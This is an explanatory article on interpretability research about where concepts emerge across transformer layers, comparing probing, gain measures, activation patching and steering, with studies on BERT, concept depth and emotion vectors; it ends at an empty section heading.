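# Where Concepts Emerge Across the Layers of a Transformer, and How to Find the Layer

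## What it means for a concept to appear at a layer

A transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models, processes text through a stack of layers. Some small models have 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Each layer adjusts the vectors of numbers it receives from the layer below. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, have found that the vectors carry information about concepts such as truthfulness, sentiment and fear. They often report a layer at which a concept "appears" or "emerges". These reports are useful to anyone who has to choose a layer at which to monitor a concept or use it to change the model's behaviour. But "appears" can mean at least five different things, and the layer can differ depending on which meaning is used, even for the same concept in the same model.

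### One sentence through the layers

Suppose a language model has to continue the text "She is not afraid of the". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (we'll assume each word here is one token). It then looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector of several hundred numbers in a small model and thousands in a large one. At this stage, the vector for "afraid" contains no information about the words around it.

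The layers change that. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step, which most papers call the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, so this is the step that can bring the "not" to the position of "afraid". The MLP works on each position separately. Neither step replaces the vector: each computes an output of the same length and adds it on. If h(0) is the embedding of a token and h(l) is its vector after layer l, then

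h(l) = h(l−1) + attention output + MLP output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own but through which all the layers pass information to one another. The formula leaves out two details that Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, write out in full. A normalisation function rescales the input to each step, and the MLP receives the stream after attention has already added to it:

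b(l) = h(l−1) + Attention(Norm(h(l−1)))

h(l) = b(l) + MLP(Norm(b(l)))

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In the example, "dark" might get a high probability. Only the part of the stream that lies along the matrix's token directions affects the scores. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) studied nine models of roughly GPT-2-small size. In these models, most layers kept their intermediate content roughly at right angles to the token directions, and only the last few layers wrote the prediction onto them. So a concept can be present in the stream for many layers with little direct effect on the next word.

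Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the final stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of layers 1 to L. Layer 3's output is still one of the terms at layer 30, and any layer in between can read it. Elhage and colleagues write that this information persists unless another layer deletes it by writing the negative of what it reads, and they saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this.

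Layers may often delete what earlier layers wrote. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the cosine similarity between what each layer of Llama 3.1 70B adds and the stream it adds to. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The values were mostly positive in some early layers, then largely negative for the rest of the first half, which suggests erasing, and turned positive from about the middle. The measure covers the whole stream, on ten maths problems, so it doesn't show which concepts the layers erased, but it is a reason not to assume that a concept stays in the stream once a layer has written it.

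The sum describes a finished run, and *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* discusses the mistake of using it to predict the effect of an intervention. If a researcher adds a vector at layer 10, all the later layers receive different input and, since MLPs and normalisation are non-linear, they add different outputs. The change at layer 30 therefore includes these differences as well as the added vector.

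### Directions, probes and interventions

An activation is the value that part of the network takes on a given input, here the residual stream of one token at one layer. Suppose the stream had only three numbers, and at some layer it averaged (4, 1, 5) over texts about frightened people and (1, 1, 1) over texts about calm people. Subtracting the calm average from the frightened one gives (3, 0, 4). Taking this difference of means is the simplest way to obtain a concept direction. A concept direction is one along which texts that express a concept differ from texts that do not. Dividing the difference by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0, 0.8).

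We project a new activation (3, 2, 4) onto d by multiplying the numbers pairwise and adding the products: 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The frightened average projects to 6.4 and the calm average to 1.4, so the new text's score is closer to the frightened average.

A linear probe computes the same kind of score, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, but learns its weights from labelled examples. Alain and Bengio put such probes at many layers of image-recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A concept is decodable at a layer if a probe can recover it from that layer.

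Ablation means removing something to see what depends on it. Ablating d from the activation above means subtracting 5 × d, which leaves (0, 2, 0), with a projection of zero. The calm texts have an average projection of 1.4, so zero is not neutral, and the ablated activation is in a state that neither group of texts typically produces. Other directions may also still encode the concept, so *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends fitting a new probe to the ablated activations before interpreting the result. Researchers also ablate larger parts, such as a whole layer or the attention link between two tokens.

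Steering adds a multiple of the concept direction d to an activation while the model runs. Adding 2 × d to the same activation gives (4.2, 2, 5.6) and raises its projection onto d to 7.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes a version that uses a clean and a corrupted prompt that differ in a controlled way. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and, at one layer, replaces the residual stream with the one from the clean run. If this restores the clean output, that layer carries information that matters for the output. The researcher then repeats the swap at each of the remaining layers.

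### Five claims in one phrase

The least demanding claim is that one can decode the concept at layer l. The evidence is a probe's accuracy on texts it wasn't trained on, which must be compared with baselines, as Darade and Thorat (2026) show in *Represented Is Not Computed*. They trained ten-layer transformers to report the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 0, the answer is 15. The textbook method divides N by B^D, rounds down, and takes the remainder after division by B, so the quotient N/B^D is a natural quantity to probe for. At layer 2, probes at the D token recovered it with an R² of 0.96, meaning they accounted for 96% of its variation. But a linear fit on the raw values of N, B and D, without any network, reached 0.50, and probes on untrained networks also did well. When Darade and Thorat counted only what training had added, the best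 layer for the quotient was 6 instead of 2.

A second claim is that the model computes the concept at layer l, adding information that the stream at that position did not hold before. A jump in probe accuracy from one layer to the next suggests this, but attention may only have copied the information from another token, where an earlier layer computed it. Patching just before and just after a component gives better evidence. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) did this in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, using two-layer models that must close nested brackets in the right order. To do so, a model must find the most recent bracket that is still open. Patching the stream at the closing bracket before the second layer's attention step restored essentially none of the correct answers. Patching it right after that step restored all of them, which places the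 retrieval in that step.

Some researchers instead say that a concept appears at the layer where its direction stops changing. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, measures this with the dot product of the unit directions at neighbouring layers, d(l) · d(l−1), which is near 1 when the direction has barely changed. This measure is geometric and requires no intervention on the model. A concept may be decodable before its direction settles, because the representations of two groups of texts can be far apart while the direction between them is still changing. Henry's companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), describes the layer where the direction has settled as where the concept is "most reliably read", rather than where it is located.

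Another claim is that the model uses the concept from layer l onward. To support it, a researcher has to remove or replace the information at different depths and measure the effect on the output. In models with layers numbered 0 to 9, Darade and Thorat stopped the answer positions from attending to the D token. Blocking this attention in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, blocking it in layers 2 to 9 lowered accuracy to 91%, and blocking it in layers 1 to 9 lowered accuracy to 35%. So the answer depended heavily on what layer 1's attention took from the D position, which was the state produced by layer 0.

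They then used patching to replace everything the answer positions received from the D token with its counterpart from a run with a different D, and the model gave the other run's answer 99.84% of the time. Patching from a run with a different N or B did not change the answer. A quotient would have depended on N and B, so the answer positions were receiving the digit position from the D token, not the quotient that the probes had found at layer 2. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap between decoding and use.

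Steering directly tests the last claim, that changing the concept at layer l alters behaviour. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of activities while they added an emotion direction on the tokens that described some of the activities. The "blissful" direction raised the Elo score of those activities (a rating computed from the pairwise choices) by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. This is good evidence that the model's choices respond to these directions in the steered layers, but weaker evidence that the unsteered model relies on them at exactly those layers, because strong enough steering might work where the model normally has little of the concept. Csordás and colleagues found that the stream grows longer with depth, so a vector of fixed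 length disturbs a late layer less than an early one. Sofroniew and colleagues allow for this by stating steering strength relative to the stream's average length at the steered layer.

### Choices that come before the experiment

Even with the claim settled, the layer number depends on which token position one examines. In "She is not afraid of the", the position of "not" cannot contain information from "afraid", because the model attends only to earlier tokens. At "afraid", the word alone suggests fear from the first layers on. Sofroniew and colleagues compared statements that someone feels an emotion with statements that they do not. In early layers, the emotion's direction was about equally active at the emotion word in both, and it dropped to near zero in the negated version only by the late layers. In this example, one would therefore find fear-related wording at an early layer, but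 would have to look later for fear that the sentence attributes to someone.

They also tried texts that describe two people's emotions and then mention the people again. At a word like "her", the representation of that person's emotion was weak in early layers and stronger in later ones. So the first layer where a concept appears depends on the token, even within the same model.

Averaging over tokens blends such cases together. Sofroniew and colleagues built their directions by averaging over each story's tokens from the 50th on, by which point the emotion should be clear, while Henry reads only the final token. One token may predict what a model is about to write much better than its neighbours do. In Sofroniew and colleagues' conversations, the emotion scores at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, had a correlation of 0.87 with the scores in the reply, compared with 0.59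 for the scores at the punctuation mark that ended the user's message.

Layer numbering is not standard. According to Hugging Face's *BERT* page, its widely used software library returns a list of hidden states that starts with the embedding, so a 12-layer model returns 13 entries and entry 0 comes before any layer has run. Henry leaves the embedding out and calls the first layer's output layer 0, so his layer 10 is the library's entry 11. Csordás and colleagues write h(l) for the stream that enters layer l, while Dimakopoulos and colleagues use it for the stream that leaves layer l. Some models also normalise the last hidden state before returning it, according to Hugging Face's *Model outputs* page, so a sudden change at the final layer may come from the software. An error of one layer is small in a model with 80 layers, but in the digit-extraction models it was the difference between 91%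 and 35% accuracy.

To compare models of different sizes, researchers usually use relative depth, the layer's position as a fraction of the total. Wolfram and Schein (2025) give the best support for this in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 open models and, for each text at each layer, found the ten other texts with the most similar activations. These neighbours changed with depth within a model but were similar at corresponding depths in every pair of models. Csordás and colleagues found the same correspondence when they fitted linear maps between two Qwen models of different depths.

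Corresponding layers in different models match only roughly in relative depth. In one of Wolfram and Schein's examples, Llama-3.1-8B's tenth layer and Gemma-2-9B's twentieth share seven of a text's ten neighbours. Those models have 32 and 42 layers, so the two layers are at 31% and 48% of the depth. A gap of a few percentage points between two models probably means little, and a difference in layer numbering alone can produce one. For example, Henry finds that layer 10 of Pythia-1.4B, a 24-layer model, best separates positive from negative sentiment, and puts it at 42% depth. He counts from zero, so this is the output of the eleventh layer, and counting from one would put it at 46%.

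Developers of closed models may give a layer's position only as a fraction of the model's depth. In the Claude study, for example, the main layer is "about two-thirds of the way through the model". A paper may also report results for a layer without comparing it with any others. Dimakopoulos and colleagues read and steered only at the middle layer of each of their three models, because earlier work had located factual associations there, so their results don't show whether another layer would have worked better.

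## Probes trained at every layer

The usual way to find where a concept becomes decodable is to train a separate probe at each layer and compare their accuracy. This method takes little compute, works for any concept with labelled examples, and leaves the model unchanged. It produces a curve of accuracy across layers, so a researcher has to choose a baseline and a rule to select a single layer. Changing the rule can shift the selected layer by more than a third of the model's depth.

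### From labelled texts to a curve

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, followed the standard procedure for four concepts, including ambition. They first had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 11,854 short labelled passages in pairs. Both passages in a pair imitated the same sentence from an old book, one with ambition and one without. In one pair, one speaker aims for a million followers this year, while the other only wants the followers to see something.

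They then ran the passages through seven open models and saved the activations at each layer. A passage has many tokens but a probe takes a single vector, so they tried both the final token's activation and the average over all tokens. At each layer they trained a new linear probe on 70% of the passages, kept 10% for validation, and measured accuracy on the remaining 20%. Plotting this accuracy against depth gives the curve. For the final token in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, accuracy was 81% at layer 1, 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32.

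Accuracy on the training texts would be almost worthless here, because a probe on this model has 4,096 weights, enough to classify up to about four thousand passages perfectly even with random labels.

### Controls

Held-out accuracy can also be high for reasons that have little to do with the model. If ambitious passages often contain the word "aim", a classifier given only the words of a text, without their order or any activations, will do well too. This classifier's accuracy is called the word-only baseline.

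The embedding layer allows a similar check inside the model, because at that point no layer has combined any words. In the ambition experiment, a probe on the average of a passage's embeddings reached 87%, while a probe on the final token's embedding stayed near 50%. The final-token probe reached 81% at layer 1 and 92% at layer 32. The early rise from 50% suggests that the model detects ambition almost immediately, but 81% is lower than the result from averaging the embeddings, and 92% is only five points higher. The layers did matter in longer texts of 32 sentences, where probes on a running average stopped tracking ambition but the outputs of probes on the latest token still rose and fell with it.

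Random labels test how much the probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as on materials. Their control task is for probes that label single words, for example with parts of speech. It gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same in the training and test texts. If "walk" happens to get "adjective", it is an adjective everywhere, and the probe can only succeed by memorising such pairs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, gives the resulting correction:

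selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

For other concepts, the control has to account for whatever shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still beat this control by an average of .284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and .263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

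Abdelwahab and colleagues used a weaker check. They trained probes on random labels and tested them on the true labels, and accuracy fell to about 50%. But random labels carry no information about the true ones, so this would happen however well the probe could memorise.

None of these controls reliably detects a quirk that the training and test texts share. GPT-4o wrote all the ambition passages from the same prompts, so any quirky pattern in how it writes about ambition would appear in the held-out passages too. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that their test accuracy may be misleading for this reason. The remedy is to test the probes on texts from another source, such as passages written by people. If accuracy then drops sharply in the early layers but stays high in later ones, the early scores probably came from the quirk.

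### One curve, four answers

Suppose a model has twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11, and the probes for some yes-or-no concept give these results:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .58 | .60 | .62 | .66 | .71 | .80 | .88 | .91 | .92 | .925 | .92 | .91 |
| Gain over previous layer | – | .02 | .02 | .04 | .05 | .09 | .08 | .03 | .01 | .005 | −.005 | −.01 |

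The word-only baseline is .65. Each accuracy has a standard error of .02, which is roughly what 400 test texts would give.

Four rules for choosing the layer give four different answers on the same curve. The first layer to score more than two standard errors above the word baseline, a threshold of .69, is layer 4. The steepest rise, from .71 to .80, ends at layer 5. The first layer to reach 95% of the maximum (.95 × .925 = .879) is layer 6. The peak is at layer 9. Counting from one, these are the fifth, sixth, seventh and tenth of twelve layers, so the concept's location ranges from 42% to 83% of the model's depth, depending on the rule.

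The peak is the least reliable of these answers. Accuracy varies by less than one standard error from layer 7 on, so another sample of texts could easily put the peak at a different layer. Layer 6 passes its threshold by only .001. The answer of layer 4 depends on the baseline. Without one, a researcher would compare the curve with chance (.50) and conclude that the concept is present at layer 0, where accuracy is already four standard errors above chance.

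### Does BERT follow a pipeline?

The best-known claim from layer-by-layer probing comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), which argued that BERT's layers represent the steps of sentence analysis in the same order that older language software performed them. BERT is a Google model that learned to fill in masked words from the text on both sides. The older software tagged parts of speech, parsed the grammar, and then worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles) and which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference).

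They used two measures on the 24-layer version of BERT. For the first, a single probe received a weighted average of all the layers and learned the weights s(l), which add up to 1. The sum of l × s(l) is then the average layer that the probe relied on. For the other measure, they trained a series of probes, starting with one that saw only the embeddings and giving each later probe one more layer. If Δ(l) is the improvement from adding layer l, the expected layer is

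(sum of l × Δ(l)) / (sum of Δ(l)), for l from 1 to 24

Both measures put parts of speech earliest, followed by two kinds of grammatical structure, semantic roles and coreference.

Tenney and colleagues showed that their averages obscure much of the variation between examples. For many tasks, the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, whereas the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They attribute the early improvements to shortcuts that solve the easy cases. For example, probes using the embeddings alone got 89% of part-of-speech tags right. Some sentences also did not follow the usual order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a city. They relabelled it as an organisation, in this case a sports team, only after identifying its semantic role as the thing being "smoked".

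Later work only partly supported the order. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same pipeline in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, but the most informative layers were consistently earlier in the multilingual model. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed a property from one layer at a time and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. Probes could detect parts of speech at every layer with over 80% accuracy, but when the words were not masked, removing this information hurt BERT's predictions most at layer 11, near the top of the model. So a property that probes detect in early layers can matter most to the model's predictions in much later ones.

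### Measuring the gain of each layer

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, objected to the habit of looking for the layer with the highest accuracy. They proposed measuring how much each layer improves on the one before:

gain(l) = accuracy(l) − accuracy(l−1)

This is the last row of the table above. The simple difference can miss something, because a layer may add new information while losing some of the old. They therefore also defined a conditional gain, for which the probe sees both layers at once:

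conditional gain(l) = accuracy(l and l−1 together) − accuracy(l−1)

*Conditional probing* (2021) had used the same construction with a fixed baseline, such as the embedding layer, instead of the previous layer. Dividing each layer's positive gain by the sum of all positive gains gives that layer's share, which makes different tasks comparable.

Gain is closer than accuracy to what "emergence" means, because the residual stream carries forward much of what earlier layers wrote. High accuracy at layer 9 may therefore come almost entirely from those layers. In the worked example, layer 9 has the highest accuracy but a gain of only .005, while layers 5 and 6 together account for .17 of the total rise of .345, or about half. Kunz and Kuhlmann compare this with a human-built pipeline, where one would locate the part-of-speech tagger at the stage that adds the tags, regardless of how long later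 stages keep them.

They tried both measures on seven 12-layer BERT models, each for a different language. One pair of tasks was to predict a word's part of speech when it was the usual one for that word and when it was not ("run" as a noun, say). The other pair was to find the word on which a given word depends grammatically, its parent, and then the parent's parent. They expected the second task in each pair to come later. The averages over the seven models were:

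| Task | Layer of highest accuracy | Layer of largest conditional gain | Share of gain in layers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual part of speech | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Unusual part of speech | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

Accuracy peaks near the middle of the model, but most of the gain in accuracy comes in the first three layers. Unusual parts of speech emerge two and a half layers later than usual ones when measured by accuracy, but earlier when measured by gain. Grandparents emerge later than parents when measured by their share of the gain, though the layer with the largest gain is almost the same for both. Results also varied between models, with accuracy for unusual parts of speech peaking at layer 4 in the Finnish model and layer 11 in the German one.

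Gain is noisier than accuracy because it is the difference of two estimates. In the worked example, gains of .09 and .08 are too close to show which layer contributed more. Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that gain would also mislead if information faded and returned from layer to layer. Finally, a gain doesn't prove that the layer computed the information. The layer may have copied it from another token, or rearranged something that was already present in a form the probe couldn't use.

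### Do complex concepts need deeper layers?

The pipeline claim has a successor for current language models. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, proposed that models typically acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers. They trained probes at every layer of nine Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The nine datasets all had yes-or-no labels, and 80% of each went to training. These are some of the accuracies for LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers:

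| Dataset | Rated | First layer | 25% depth | 50% depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities (is the city in the stated country?) | easy | .487 | .930 | .997 | .993 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | easy | .730 | .914 | .941 | .944 |
| STSA (sentences from film reviews) | easy | .678 | .513 | .847 | .935 |
| HateEval (hate speech) | easy | .725 | .806 | .805 | .831 |
| Counterfact (factual statements) | complex | .493 | .684 | .797 | .739 |
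| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | complex | .584 | .657 | .740 | .670 |
| Coinflip (is the coin still heads up?) | complex | .545 | .615 | .915 | .815 |

At a quarter of the depth, probes did well on cities and IMDb reviews and poorly on multi-step questions and coin flips, which fits the claim. The peaks are evidence against it. Among the six depths that Jin and colleagues list for this model, all three complex datasets peak at 50%, while IMDb, STSA and HateEval peak at the last layer. Under the 95% rule, the depth is again 50% for the complex datasets and 25% for IMDb and HateEval, but it is also 50% for Cities and 67% for STSA.

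The ratings are a bigger problem. Jin and colleagues call a dataset easy if probes reach high accuracy in the early or middle layers, and complex if they succeed only deeper or not at all. This makes the claim partly true by definition. They also had LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct answer the questions directly, and its accuracy ranged from .51 on coin flips to .94 on IMDb. This measure is independent of the probes, but it shows how hard a dataset is for one model. The model did worst on coin flips, although keeping track of a coin is not a complex concept for a person.

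Their rules for reading the curves also have problems. The "jumping point", layer 5 in the worked example, is the first layer whose accuracy is at least 1.1 times the previous layer's. A curve that starts high may have no jumping point. They define the "converging point" as the last layer where accuracy changes by less than 3%. In the worked example this is layer 11, although the curve is nearly flat from layer 8.

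Accuracy was misleading on two of the datasets. On CommonClaim, a set of common-knowledge statements, the probes on LLaMA-7B scored .740 at the first layer and .743 at the last. Jin and colleagues concluded that models understand this task in shallow layers. But the F1 score, which is low when a probe rarely finds the positive examples, was .03 at the first layer and .46 at the last. The early probe gave nearly every statement the more common label. On STSA, accuracy at 25% depth was .513, although the AUROC was .913. The probe ranked the sentences well but put the cut-off between positive and negative in the wrong place.

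Wording could explain much of the remaining pattern. At the first layer of LLaMA-7B, probes already scored between .68 and .73 on the datasets of reviews, hate speech and sarcasm, but were at chance on the two datasets of factual statements with a place or other entity swapped. In a review that calls a film the worst ever, the word "worst" is a strong clue. No single word shows that "The city of Lodz is in the Dominican Republic" is false, so the model has to combine the city with the country. Jin and colleagues report no word-only baseline, so it is unclear how much of the .944 on IMDb goes beyond vocabulary.

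They also showed, unintentionally, that the layer where a concept emerges can change while the concept stays the same. When they put a meaningless string such as "aaa" in front of each text, the curves for STSA and sarcasm in Gemma-2B rose at later layers. The string made the input noisier without making sentiment more complex. The position of sentiment relative to facts isn't fixed either. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) places the "belief point", its term for the layer where a concept consolidates, later for sentiment than for truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B.

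Probes can read a label from nearly the first layer when single words reveal it, but they need at least a few more layers when it depends on a combination of words. Even in a deep layer, a successful probe may still be relying on the wording. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained probes to recover the input token from each layer's activation. Recovery was easy in the earliest layers, hardest in roughly the middle half of the models, and easier again in later layers before getting harder near the end. Probes in deep layers may therefore have better access to the exact words than probes in the middle.

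### Early plateaus and late separation

Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, measured what the words contribute. They used Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that sorts tasks into six levels, from remembering a fact to creating something new. Their 1,128 questions, 188 for each level, came from two educational datasets already labeled this way. They trained probes on the final token at every layer of four models and defined the onset as the first layer where accuracy reached at least .90. The onset was layer 2 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, layer 4 of 32 in both Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model derived from Llama, and layer 11 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B. Accuracy stayed roughly flat after the onset.

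A classifier given only the words in each question reached 73% accuracy, compared with 90% for the probes and 16.7% for chance. Words alone are therefore enough for about three quarters of the probes' improvement over chance. They help because "define" and "list" are typical of questions about remembering, and "design" is typical of questions about creating. The remaining 17 points are good evidence that the activations contain more than a list of words, though the extra information may just be how the question is phrased. Every test fold mixed questions from both datasets, so training on one dataset and testing on the other would have been a stricter check.

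These results count against a simple link between a concept's complexity and the depth at which it emerges. The level of thinking a question demands is a fairly abstract property, yet in three of the four models probes could read it within the first eighth of the layers. However, the probes tested only whether a model recognises that a question asks for analysis, which requires much less than carrying out the analysis.

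Personality seems to give the opposite result. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) studied fourteen personas covering the Big Five personality traits (such as extraversion), ethical theories and political views. They took 300 statements that fit each persona and 300 that did not, ran them through three 32-layer models, and recorded the final token's activation at each layer. They then reduced the activations to their main directions of variation and measured how far apart the two groups of statements were, rather than training a probe at each layer. The separation was largest in the final third of the layers.

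Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, found nearly the reverse for the Big Five. They trained probes to classify each of 60 questionnaire items by trait. Accuracy rose steeply, was high by about 20% of the depth, and stayed high through the last layer. Both studies included Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the choice of model can't explain the difference.

Harada and Hamada's suggestion that models recognise a trait early and prepare to express it in their own behaviour later may be true, but it doesn't fit this comparison well, because Cintas and colleagues also only had the models read statements. The tasks differed, since one was to tell extraverted statements from others and the other was to tell extraversion from agreeableness, but the difference in measures is probably more important. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the distance between the centres of the two groups grew from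 about 0.4 at layer 1 to about 27 at layer 31 for the Big Five. Csordás and colleagues found that residual stream vectors grow longer with depth. This increases all distances, even if the groups are no easier to tell apart.

Cintas and colleagues also report the silhouette score, which such growth does not affect. It compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group, and runs from about 0 for overlapping groups to 1 for cleanly separated ones. For the five traits, the score rose from between .50 and .64 at layer 1 to between .79 and .81 at layer 31, so the groups were partly separate from the start and became more distinct with depth. A probe might well have distinguished them long before the final third, in which case the two studies would not conflict.

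## Sentence pairs that separate wording from meaning

Because a probe can succeed by recognising vocabulary, researchers also compare prompts that use almost the same words. For example, "I just took 1000mg of Tylenol" and "I just took 8000mg of Tylenol" differ by one digit, but the first dose is safe and the second is life-threatening. If a fear score is about equal for both prompts in early layers and clearly higher for the second in later layers, the model has probably combined the number with the drug's name somewhere in between.

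Let s(l, t) be the projection of the activation at layer l and token t onto a concept direction. For two prompts A and B, the quantity to plot is

difference(l, t) = s(l, t) in A − s(l, t) in B

Part of the result follows from the architecture. Before the changed token, the difference is zero at every layer, since the model attends only to earlier tokens and these are identical. At the changed token the embeddings differ, so the scores can differ before any layer has run. At each later token the embeddings match again. The difference there starts at zero, and any other value means that attention has brought in information from the changed token. (Inserting a word such as "not" shifts the later tokens by one place, so one has to compare matching words instead of matching positions.)

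A probe can often classify texts full of emotion words from single words, so its success on them doesn't show that it detects meaning. A pair of sentences that differ only in a dose isn't conclusive either, because attention may have copied the digit to later tokens. Testing more than two doses helps. If the fear score rises steadily from safe doses to dangerous ones, it is unlikely to be explained by which digits appear.

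### Taking out the emotion words

A less strict approach is to use different texts for each emotion, all without emotion words. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) used 96 short vignettes for eight emotions, each in three kinds of situation. One vignette about grief describes a table set for two, with cold coffee, a photo and a small urn. Another 96 texts covered the same topics without emotional content. For comparison, Keeman also used 80 texts with explicit emotion words, such as "devastated".

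He trained probes at every layer of six models for two tasks. One was to tell emotional vignettes from neutral texts, and the other was to say which of the eight emotions a text conveyed. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Model | Emotional or neutral: layer where the score levels off at about 1 | Which emotion, with emotion words | Which emotion, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
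| Llama-3.2-1B | 6 of 16 | 1.000 | .954 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 4 of 16 | .999 | .933 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4 of 32 | 1.000 | .988 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 3 of 32 | 1.000 | .981 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5 of 42 | 1.000 | .989 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 4 of 42 | 1.000 | .987 |

Probes could detect emotional content in text without emotion words within the first 9% to 38% of the layers. Identifying the specific emotion was harder without those words, especially in the smallest models. Vivid writing does not explain the early detection. When Keeman tested the probe on 24 neutral stories with as much sensory detail as the vignettes, the average probability it assigned to their being emotional was .04, compared with .999 for the vignettes.

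Keeman concludes that models first detect emotional content and identify the specific emotion later, by a separate mechanism. The probe results are weak evidence for this order. A two-way question is easier than an eight-way one, so its probe can reach ceiling accuracy earlier even if both kinds of information build up together. An ablation experiment is more informative about the role of context. Keeman disabled the attention step of one layer at a time in Llama-3.2-1B Instruct and counted the layers where this cut accuracy by more than 20%. Of the 16 layers, one met this threshold for texts with emotion words and 12 did for the vignettes. The 8B and 9B models had at most one such layer for either kind of text. In a small model, then, emotion words seem to provide a shortcut, and without them the model has to gather information at many layers.

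Removing emotion words does not remove all the vocabulary that goes with an emotion. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) uses one of the stricter procedures to build a set of vignettes in which a text about rage may not contain "furious", "livid" or even "lost his temper". A clinical psychologist wrote the texts under this rule, and checks against emotion lexicons and with a sentiment scorer then caught words that had slipped through. But the word "urn" would pass all of these checks, even though it rarely appears in cheerful stories.

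Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much such associated words reveal. He represented each story by the average of its words' static embeddings, fixed vectors learned from how words occur together. This method uses no transformer layers and ignores word order. A language model wrote the stories, which covered twelve emotions, and was instructed never to name the emotion. On topics held out from training, the averages separated each emotion from the others with an AUROC of .84 to .88. Classification among the twelve emotions was correct 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. In a collection of comments written by people, leaving out every comment with an emotion word or synonym lowered the AUROC by only about .01.

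Barenholtz did not test Keeman's vignettes, so it is unclear how much of the detection at layer 3 or 4 comes from words like "urn". He does say that his method cannot reproduce or explain away evidence from a set of prompts where one quantity changes and the wording stays nearly constant. His example is the study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### 171 emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding". Claude wrote twelve stories for each word on each of 100 topics, for a total of 205,200. They instructed Claude to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations and dialogue, and never to use the word or a direct synonym.

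They then ran the stories through the model and, at each layer, averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward. The vector for emotion e at layer l is a difference of means:

v(e, l) = average over the stories for e − average over all 171 emotions

Such a vector can also pick up things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran neutral dialogues through the model and found the directions along which the activations varied most (the principal components). They removed from every emotion vector the components that together explained half of the variance. The main findings also held without this step.

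Barenholtz's results suggest that vectors built in this way could depend a good deal on vocabulary, which is why the tests with matched prompts matter. These tests are also why most of the study's analyses use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, layers around that depth represent in abstract form the emotion that influences the next tokens. For the model's preferences between activities, however, they measured and steered in the middle layers, which their analyses had identified as the ones that mattered for that behaviour.

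### Four tests across layers

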